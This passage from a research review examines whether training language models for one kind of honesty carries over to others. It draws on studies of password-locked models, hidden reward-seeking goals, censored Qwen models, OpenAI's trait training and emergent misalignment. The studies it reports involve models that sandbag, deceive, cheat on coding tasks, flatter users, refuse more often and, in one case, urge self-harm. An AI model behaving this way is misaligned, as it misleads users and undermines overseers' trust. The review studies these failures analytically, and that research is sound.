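The combined method also reached about 80% on Secret Side Constraint, but it did worse in the other two settings. On Password Lock, it recovered 58% of the unlocked model's performance. Progress was smallest in the auditing game, where the honesty rate was 36% after fine-tuning and 10% with prompting.

The password-locked model may not be lying, because it may have learned to imitate a weaker model when the password is missing without representing its answers as false. When shown its solutions as quoted text, it could usually tell the wrong ones from the right ones (AUROC 0.87). When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, the imagined user pointed out an error after 77% of wrong solutions, but also after 40% of right ones. Adding random noise to the model's internal activity worked extremely well here, though it did little in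 the other settings. Noise is unlikely to make a model more honest, so the locked behaviour may be so fragile that almost any disturbance breaks it.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving raise the same problem for lie detection research. They found that models trained to lie often do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes earlier results on detecting their lies hard to interpret. A model trained to deny a secret might come to believe the denial, or produce it as a reflex. If so, a low score in such a setting is not evidence that honesty failed to transfer, and a high score is not clear evidence that it did.

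The auditing game tests whether a model knows its own goals, which is a different kind of knowledge from a fact about mathematics or the wording of a prompt. Wang and colleagues are unsure how well the model understands its goal, and therefore what the highest attainable score is. The scoring is also stricter than on MASK, because a reply passes only if it reveals the model's reward-seeking tendencies, so avoiding the question does not help. Given a good honesty prompt, the untrained model was about as likely to confess at least once in four replies as the fine-tuned model was in a single reply.

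### A partial replication on censored models

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tried similar data on models that had not been trained to lie for an experiment. Chinese developers train their models to avoid subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Qwen3 models often state falsehoods about these subjects but sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently have the knowledge. The researchers wrote 90 questions on 12 such subjects and collected more than 1,500 facts that good answers should mention.

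They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on adapted versions of Anthropic's two data formats, which contain nothing about the censored subjects, and both models became more truthful. Over ten replies per question, the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, correctly disclosed 26% of the facts before fine-tuning and 73% after. This score measures honesty under pressure better than a count of false statements does, because a model cannot raise it by refusing or hedging.

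Some of the gain did not depend on honesty data. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard collection of instructions and replies, also made the models more truthful, though less so than the honesty data did. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that any further training may undo some of the censorship, or that learning to follow instructions may itself promote honesty. When they paired the same chat questions with replies written by DeepSeek, the models became less truthful, so the source of the training text also matters. The comparison between 26% and 73% is with the untrained model, so the difference includes whatever ordinary fine-tuning would have achieved.

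The team also found that honest replies written by the censored models themselves generally worked better than replies from Western models. Chaurasia and colleagues, by contrast, had found that a model's own mistakes worked poorly for teaching it to confess. The two results are compatible because the first concerns the honest replies and the second concerns the wrong answers in the training text. The replication is not fully independent, since Samuel Marks of Anthropic is an author of both studies.

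### Fifteen traits in 5% of the training

Jagadeesh and colleagues ran a broader experiment at OpenAI. Because their 33 alignment tests correlated only weakly with one another, they trained general tendencies directly. They defined fifteen "beneficial traits", including truthfulness, openness to correction, fairness and careful planning. A language model then wrote difficult conversations and criteria for scoring the replies. Each conversation combined one trait with one of twelve domains, such as law, education or engineering.

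In one conversation, a user is drafting a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease. The assistant had cited a 2020 clinical trial that the user cannot find. A reply scores well under the criteria if it clearly retracts the claim, invents no new citations, separates the evidence on Crohn's disease from that on ulcerative colitis, and makes only claims the user can check.

The researchers trained two copies of a model with reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computing power. The baseline copy received only OpenAI's standard training mixture. For the other, they replaced 5% of that mixture with trait conversations. On new conversations of the same kind, the trait-trained model's average trait score was 0.607, compared with 0.406 for the baseline. Its truthfulness score was 0.542, compared with 0.371.

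They then ran 53 other tests, some public and some internal to OpenAI, covering deception, cheating on tasks, health advice and other subjects. The trait-trained model beat the baseline on 44 of them, with an average difference of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. The significance calculations account for variation between test questions but not between training runs.

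Jagadeesh and colleagues report that the trait-trained model also scored higher on the three tests that matter most for honesty, which are MASK, DeceptionBench and Anthropic's sycophancy questions. They plot these results over the course of training but do not state the size of the gains. The MASK chart covers only scores from about 0.15 to 0.50, so neither model came close to a perfect score. These gains are the best evidence so far that one course of training can improve non-deception and sycophancy resistance together, on tests that its developers did not design for the purpose.

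### Training on health conversations alone

In a narrower version of the experiment, the researchers filled the 5% with only health conversations and rewarded beneficial behaviour in them. They compared this model with the same baseline on 19 tests outside health. It did better on 17, significantly so on 14, and significantly worse on 1. The average gain was 11.3 points.

One of these tests uses the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to measure deception. The score for avoiding deception was 0.595 for the baseline and 0.663 for the health-trained model. Another tests whether the model cheats on programming tasks that it cannot complete legitimately. The score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, though the health-trained model still cheated a good deal. Both differences were significant, but the 3.7-point gain on a general test of misaligned behaviour was not.

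The team also ran the reverse experiment, training a model on trait conversations from every domain except health and science. This model improved on health and mental-health tests about as much as the full version did. Beneficial behaviour therefore seems to transfer between subjects in both directions. Practice with the material cannot explain the reduction in cheating, because a conversation about medication and a programming task share almost no vocabulary or subject knowledge.

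### Checking other explanations

To test whether the conversations alone explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded generic helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. This model was not significantly better than the baseline on any of ten representative tests, while the trait-trained model was significantly better on seven. Few of the single-behaviour experiments have a control this well matched. However, only one of the ten tests is explicitly about deception, and none uses MASK or the sycophancy questions.

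The trait-trained model's higher refusal rate is a more serious worry. It refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment tests, versus 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of the time in ordinary chats, versus 1.5%. The researchers therefore compared the two models only on prompts that neither refused. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, with an average gain of 0.110.

That average depends heavily on which tests are included. The average gain was 0.199 on the seven of the twenty tests that measure the trained traits themselves, and 0.061 on the other thirteen. The table shows the results most relevant to honesty.

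| Test | Baseline refusals (%) | Refusals after trait training (%) | Baseline score without refusals | Score without refusals after trait training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (a trained trait) | 2.1 | 3.2 | 0.377 | 0.544 |
| Metacognitive transparency (a trained trait) | 2.9 | 3.4 | 0.331 | 0.479 |
| Chain-of-thought deception | 11.5 | 17.7 | 0.613 | 0.610 |
| Multimodal deception | 8.3 | 15.9 | 0.617 | 0.629 |
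| Anti-scheming | 27.3 | 37.4 | 0.549 | 0.551 |
| Deceptive tool use | 14.5 | 30.6 | 0.050 | 0.122 |
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | 3.4 | 1.7 | 0.145 | 0.364 |

With refusals excluded, the gain was close to zero on three of the four deception tests that are separate from the trained traits. On the fourth, deceptive tool use, the score more than doubled but was still very low. By contrast, on code cheating, the trait-trained model refused less often and cheated less when it did answer.

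The comparison may understate the improvement in honesty because it excludes refusals, and the model may now refuse the prompts that were most likely to make it lie. A refusal is also better for the user than a lie. But a model that refuses has not told the truth, and honesty as a whole also includes being willing to state what the model knows.

The refusal analysis does not cover MASK, DeceptionBench or the sycophancy questions. On MASK, more evasion could account for some or all of the gain. The researchers also did not repeat the analysis for the model trained on health conversations, so refusals could account for some of its 6.8-point gain on chain-of-thought deception.

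A model might also learn to recognise tests and behave better only on them. To check for this, the team looked at the 16 tests, out of 53, that use real data from the deployed product. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. The average gain over all 53 tests was 9.1 points, so the other 37 must have gained about 11.5 on average, roughly three times as much. Real conversations may leave less room for improvement, since most users do not try to make a model misbehave. Part of the gain on the other tests may also depend on their artificial style.

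The trait-trained model was also more capable, scoring 4.7 points higher than the baseline on graduate-level science questions and 7.1 points higher on difficult software engineering tasks. Both differences were significant. Jagadeesh and colleagues present this as reassurance that the training did no harm, but it also makes the results harder to interpret, because better reasoning alone can raise scores on factual and health tests. The team reports capability scores only for the two main models, so it is unclear whether the copy trained for generic helpfulness also became more capable.

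The researchers also tested how easily a hostile prompt could undo the training. When a prompt told the models to give bad medical guidance, the baseline's average score on five health and mental-health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt asking for careful medical help raised both models' scores by about the same amount, so the trained model had not become harder to steer in general. This suggests that the training changed more than surface habits, although the five tests do not directly measure lying or sycophancy.

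### Which honesty behaviour transferred?

The fifteen-trait experiments cannot fill a row of the transfer matrix because their training included something close to each of the four honesty components. The matches below are approximate because the traits come from a different list of concerns.

| Trained trait | What the training rewards | Closest honesty component |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Making the strongest claim that the evidence supports, with its uncertainty intact | Calibration and non-deception |
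| Metacognitive transparency | Showing assumptions, uncertainty and self-corrections | Calibration and self-report accuracy |
| Constraint-honest pragmatism | Pursuing a goal without quietly breaking its rules | Honest conduct, and so indirectly non-deception |
| De-escalatory firmness | Handling conflict calmly without giving in | Sycophancy resistance |

If the trait-trained model resists a user's pressure better than the baseline, learning to be truthful may have made it less sycophantic, or training in de-escalatory firmness may have taught it not to give in. A single conversation can also train several components at once. In the turmeric example, a good reply admits an earlier error, avoids a fabrication and states the evidence with suitable caution.

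Training only on health conversations changes the subject but does not separate the traits. If those conversations covered the same traits, the model might cheat less on code because it learned constraint-honest pragmatism on medical problems and then applied it to programming. That would be transfer of one behaviour between domains. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may share underlying features with the trained traits, and they see this as part of their hypothesis that alignment depends on a small number of broad tendencies.

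Calibration has the least support from the tests. The model learned to express uncertainty, and its health answers became more cautious about diagnoses, but none of the tests the team names compares the model's stated confidence with how often it is right.

OpenAI employees designed the traits, trained the models and built many of the tests, and models graded at least part of the results. The public tests only partly address this lack of independence, because the researchers ran those too. No one seems to have independently replicated the result or criticised the paper in detail since its publication in June 2026. The exact result would be hard to reproduce because it depends on OpenAI's standard training mixture and internal tests.

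An outside team could still test the central claim on an open model, because the paper defines all fifteen traits and twelve domains. The team could train one copy of the model only on truthfulness conversations and another only on de-escalatory firmness conversations. As a control for each, it could train another copy on the same conversations with generic rewards. It could then score every copy on all four honesty components.

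## Training that damages one honesty behaviour

If the four honesty behaviours come from one disposition, training that damages one of them should damage the others too. The attempt to worsen calibration by making a model sycophantic was a poor test of this because the model barely became sycophantic. Other researchers have caused damage more easily. They trained models on wrong advice or insecure code, or to be warmer, then measured lying, sycophancy or factual errors on unrelated questions.

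### Bad answers on one subject

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad output makes it misbehave on unrelated prompts. The best-known case is the insecure-code result behind the persona account. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) credits the discovery to Betley and colleagues, whose fine-tuned GPT-4o told users to electrocute themselves and argued for eradicating humanity. Later teams produced the effect with bad medical, legal and financial advice. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues produced it by teaching models to game the scoring of harmless tasks.

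Most of these studies report a single misalignment rate, the share of answers to a few open questions that a judge model rates as misaligned. That rate counts lies together with threats and dangerous advice, so it gives little information about honesty. Domingues and colleagues instead scored eight behaviours separately, including deception (with questions from MASK), sycophancy and hallucination. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data. For twelve of the datasets they also trained a matched control on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls' behaviour barely changed. They required at least 4,000 examples per dataset, so there is no such breakdown for *School of Reward Hacks*, which has about 1,000.

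Their measure is the rise in the rate of bad behaviour as a share of the room it had to rise:

$$\Delta=\frac{r_{\text{after}}-r_{\text{before}}}{1-r_{\text{before}}}$$

A model that lies in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards has a shift of 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. The table gives each model's average shift over the datasets.

| Model | Deception | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
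| Ministral 3 14B | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.730 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.406 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.408 | 0.223 | 0.320 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.587 | 0.116 | 0.200 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.271 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.334 | 0.173 | 0.262 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.003 |

Deception rose in every model, though barely in Qwen3.8 27B, where the training method may have applied to too little of its unusual architecture. Sycophancy and hallucination did not reliably rise with it. Gemma 4 31B became much more deceptive without becoming more sycophantic or hallucinating more. Its untrained deception rate was between 46% and 70%, the range for all eight models, so its shift of 0.425 means a rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points. The shifts in deception and sycophancy correlate at 0.45 across the eight models, but at −0.52 without Ministral, which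 changed most, and Qwen3.8, which barely changed.

The usual misalignment rate, measured with Betley and colleagues' eight questions, also predicts some honesty behaviours better than others. It accounts for 77% of the variation between fine-tuned models in hallucination, 43% in sycophancy and 28% in deception. After training on wrong mathematics, the misalignment rate was zero but deception had shifted by 0.31. If a single tendency towards bad behaviour produced all three, the rate would predict them about equally well, unless the deception test is much noisier than the others.

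Two of the datasets train a failure of honesty, one sycophancy and the other hallucination. Domingues and colleagues excluded the trained behaviour from each score. The remaining behaviours shifted by an average of 0.33 after sycophancy training and 0.31 after hallucination training. Damage to one honesty behaviour therefore spreads to other behaviours, but these averages include toxic content, discrimination and weapons questions as well as honesty. The damage looks like a general worsening of conduct. Similarly, the strong factor in Petrova and Burden's tests covered privacy as well as truthfulness.

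Each model had one training run per dataset. Some of the damage may be lost knowledge rather than dishonesty. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on capability tests, and the judges could mistake ignorance for a lie because they compared replies with the true fact, not with the model's own neutral answer. This is less of a concern for the half of the deception questions in which the prompt supplies the fact.

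### How much bad data it takes

To study dishonesty, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, trained three open models on wrong answers in five subjects and trained a control for each on normal answers. The table shows honesty scores for two of the models on the "provided facts" part of MASK, where the prompt states a fact and then gives the model a reason to deny it. Higher scores mean more honesty, and the wrong answers used for these results are the most severe version.

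| Training subject | Qwen2.5 7B, normal answers | Qwen2.5 7B, wrong answers | Qwen3 32B, normal answers | Qwen3 32B, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 43.1 | 53.3 | 35.4 | 28.5 |
| Mathematics | 62.8 | 36.5 | 37.6 | 20.1 |
| Medicine | 74.5 | 32.5 | 19.8 | 27.0 |
| Finance | 64.2 | 18.3 | 39.1 | 12.8 |
| Law | 65.7 | 16.8 | 39.1 | 9.5 |

Training on wrong answers lowered honesty in eight of the ten comparisons, and by far the most in finance and law. Llama 3.1 8B's honesty score fell from 49.3 to 15.0 after finance training and from 52.6 to 11.7 after law training. Insecure code, which made emergent misalignment famous, had the weakest effect. The odd result for medicine on Qwen3 32B may be an error, because the control has exactly the same score on another part of MASK.

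Training on wrong answers often raised the honesty score on the part of MASK that asks for disinformation. Qwen3 32B scored 36.8 after training on normal mathematics and 88.0 after training on wrong mathematics. In medicine, the scores were 75.2 and 100. The score of 100 is unlikely to mean that training on bad medical advice made the model perfectly honest. A model that has learned to give wrong answers may well produce more evasions and inconsistent beliefs, which MASK does not count as lies.

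Hu and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B on DeceptionBench, which compares a model's written reasoning with its final reply. On the sycophancy scenarios, the deception rate was 12.5% to 16.3% for the controls and 25.6% to 34.9% after training on severely wrong answers. The models also became less willing to admit ignorance when a question had no answer. The training therefore damaged behaviours close to non-deception, sycophancy resistance and, through abstention, calibration. The team did not test calibration itself or self-report accuracy.

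They claim that making 1% of the training data bad cuts honesty by more than 20%. They mixed wrong medical answers into about 10,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, so 1% is about 100 answers. The claim holds for Qwen2.5 7B, whose score on provided facts fell by 25%, or about 15 points, from its level before this training. For Llama 3.1 8B, the text reports an 8% fall, but the detailed scores show a small rise.

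| Llama 3.1 8B: share of bad data | Provided facts | Disinformation | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 47.8 | 48.0 | 70.8 |
| 0% (control) | 62.8 | 42.4 | 29.2 |
| 1% | 50.4 | 28.8 | 29.2 |
| 2% | 43.1 | 28.0 | 18.8 |
| 5% | 44.2 | 28.0 | 24.0 |
| 10% | 39.4 | 39.2 | 17.7 |
| 20% | 33.9 | 27.2 | 15.6 |
| 30% | 35.8 | 28.8 | 21.9 |

The control is the right comparison, because ordinary training alone raised one score by 15 points and lowered another by 42. Llama trained with 1% bad data scored 12 points lower than the control on provided facts, 14 points lower on disinformation and the same on statistics. The 14-point drop amounts to 17 of the 125 disinformation questions, in one training run. The scores do not fall steadily as the share of bad data grows, since 1% lowered the disinformation score as much as 30% did.

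Small amounts of bad data had an even weaker effect on DeceptionBench. Qwen2.5 7B trained with 2% bad data deceived in 41 of 180 scenarios, compared with 34 for the control. When the researchers used a different set of ordinary examples, the control deceived in 25.2% of cases and no model trained on a mixture exceeded 25.5%.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, also report that contamination of 1% to 5% is enough to cause dishonesty across subjects, and that reducing the share of bad samples improves honesty only marginally. Their paper comes from the same laboratory as Hu's and shares authors with it, so it is not an independent confirmation.

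### Training for warmth

Training a model to be warm, which is not dishonest in itself, can also damage its honesty. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote 3,667 replies from real conversations in a warmer style while keeping their content. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the new replies and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, medical questions and the disinformation part of MASK.

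The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, with increases from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. The gap in error rates between warm and original models was 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion. The gap on plain questions in the same analysis was 6.8 points, so roughly 4 of the 11 points are extra sycophancy and the rest are errors the warm models made without user pressure. The paper's summary gives a larger range of 10 to 30 points, presumably because it includes the conditions in which warm models did worst.

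Several controls suggest that warmth itself is the cause. Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same, except that Llama 8B's knowledge score fell 8.6 points, and the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. Warm replies were shorter, but the effect was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length. Simply telling a model to be warm produced a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

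The stable knowledge scores suggest that the models could have answered many of the newly missed questions correctly. But the researchers only scored answers as right or wrong and did not check them against each model's beliefs, so they cannot tell lies from mistakes. The result fits the persona account, since warm people often soften unwelcome truths. It also shows that a trait outside honesty can affect sycophancy resistance, so when two honesty behaviours decline together, a change in something like warmth may have caused both declines.

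### Users who reward flattery

Hu and colleagues came close to testing whether rewarding flattery increases deception. They simulated therapy conversations in which some users wanted support for harmful choices, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the conversations that users rated highest. The model's deception rate on DeceptionBench was 27.9% when no users wanted such support, 30.5% when a tenth did and 36.5% when all did. The increase at one tenth is about five scenarios out of 180, and even the largest increase, 8.6 points, has a standard error of about 5 points. With a second training method, which also learned from the lowest-rated conversations, the rate reached only 32.2%.

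If one disposition governed how models respond to users who reward harmful validation, a model's sycophancy before training should predict how harmful it becomes. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, tested seven safety benchmarks as predictors. They trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with reinforcement learning, three times each, in three simulated settings. Half the users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded such validation, and the rest gave sensible feedback. The harm score measures how much more the model encourages harm, or echoes a user's politics, with gameable users than with the others.

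| Setting | Correlation between sycophancy resistance before training and harm after it |
|---|---|
| General chatbot giving advice on risky behaviour | −0.87 |
| Political questions | −0.57 |
| Therapy chatbot | +0.31 |

In the advice setting, models that had resisted sycophancy became much less harmful, and only this correlation was statistically significant. With 11 models, the confidence interval for the correlation of −0.57 runs from about −0.87 to 0.05, and the one for +0.31 runs from −0.36 to 0.77. Eshuijs and colleagues think the sycophancy score is useful only where the harmful strategy depends on guessing what the user wants. The therapy prompt states outright that a user is vulnerable.

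General capability correlated even more strongly with harm in the advice setting (+0.90), and larger models are often more sycophantic, so the sycophancy score may partly reflect capability. If the score and capability correlated at −0.9 across these models, controlling for capability would shrink the correlation between the score and harm from −0.87 to about −0.32.

### False guesses that did little damage

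In 2026, two researchers looked for training that would make a model dishonest in general, and mostly failed to find it. They gave Qwen 2.5 32B 400 blog posts and told it to infer each author's gender through reasoning and commit to an answer. It was wrong 29% of the time, often with fluent arguments. They then fine-tuned four copies of the model on this reasoning. One copy was trained on the transcripts with correct guesses and another on those with wrong guesses. The other two were both trained on the correct transcripts, but for one of them the researchers switched the final answer, so that, for example, reasoning that pointed to a woman ended with the answer "male".

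They planned to test the copies on seven unrelated benchmarks:

- the questions on subjects censored in China that Casademunt and colleagues wrote
- FalseQA, which asks questions with false premises
- TruthfulQA
- BBQ, a test of social bias
- a sycophancy test
- MASK
- Petri, in which an AI agent audits a model's conduct

The results cover the censorship questions, MASK, and an extra test of whether a model disowns a position that someone has inserted into its reply. The extra test was uninformative because the models rarely detected the insertions in the first place.

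On the censorship questions, all four copies repeated the Chinese government's framing about 14 points less often than the original model, whether the labels were true or false. The change came from fine-tuning itself, which matches Casademunt and colleagues' finding that even ordinary instruction data loosened the censorship. The result also held on Gemma 3 27B and with two other training methods.

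A wrong guess is not necessarily a lie, so the researchers tried to build a training set of lies. They sampled 16 answers per post and kept 34 that were persuasive but false. A linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity before it began to reason, recovered the author's true gender in 74% of these cases. The model therefore seems to have had the correct information and argued against it in about 25 of the 34 answers. Only the version trained on this set showed an increase in the government framing on the censorship questions, but the effect was weak, and MASK scores did not change.

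This is better evidence than the earlier null result on calibration that damage to one honesty behaviour does not easily spread to others, because the true-label copies control for everything except falsehood. However, nine of the 34 false answers may not have contradicted anything the model knew, and a set that small may be unable to change a model much. The researchers also did not run all their tests on the model trained on these answers, so the effect on sycophancy is unknown.

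### Why some damage spreads

The write-up of the blog-post experiment suggests that false training data can teach a model two different things. A model that treats its output as deliberate deception may learn to be deceptive, while one that treats it as the correct reply to a certain kind of question has only learned a wrong fact. The small effect of the 34 contradictory answers is some evidence for this, as is Li and colleagues' finding that confession training transferred best when the model also learned to give answers it could tell were false. But the teams that found wide damage did not check what their models believed about the training answers. A direct test would be to sort Hu and colleagues' wrong medical answers by whether the untrained model answers the question correctly, train on each group separately and see which group increases lying.

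How the prompt frames the task sometimes matters a great deal, as it did when users openly requested the insecure code. In Eshuijs and colleagues' study, larger models did more harm in the general advice setting but less in therapy, and telling the advice chatbot that it was a therapist removed the link between model size and harm. But in the blog post's experiments, telling the model that it was a deceiver who knew the truth and had to hide it did not shift the results consistently in either direction. A label in the prompt may be too weak to turn a harmless guess into a lie, or it may have the opposite effect by giving the model an excuse.

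The number of wrong training examples cannot fully explain the damage. About 100 wrong medical answers seem to have done some damage to Qwen2.5 7B, but the blog-post experiment trained on a similar number of wrong guesses without making the model more dishonest than the true-label control. Subject matter may count for more, since wrong advice about money or law can hurt the person who asked, unlike a wrong guess about a blogger's gender. But harmfulness cannot fully explain the damage either, because training on wrong mathematics also increased deception in Domingues and colleagues' models.

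Another difference is that the wrong answers in the emergent misalignment datasets come from outside the model, while the blog-post guesses were its own. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that a model learning only from its own replies has some protection, because reinforcement can strengthen only what it already tends to produce. Chaurasia and colleagues found that a model learned less about confessing from its own mistakes than from outside ones. An experiment could separate the effect of the data's source from that of its subject by training one copy of a model on its own wrong medical answers and another on equally wrong medical answers from elsewhere.

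The blog-post researchers also suspect that general deceptiveness requires longer episodes, in which a model successfully conceals private information and benefits from doing so several times. Some dishonesty spreads without long episodes, because most of the datasets that increased lying consist of single questions and answers. These experiments did not test whether longer episodes would produce a more coherent kind of dishonesty. Hu and colleagues' simulated therapy sessions lasted two turns by default.
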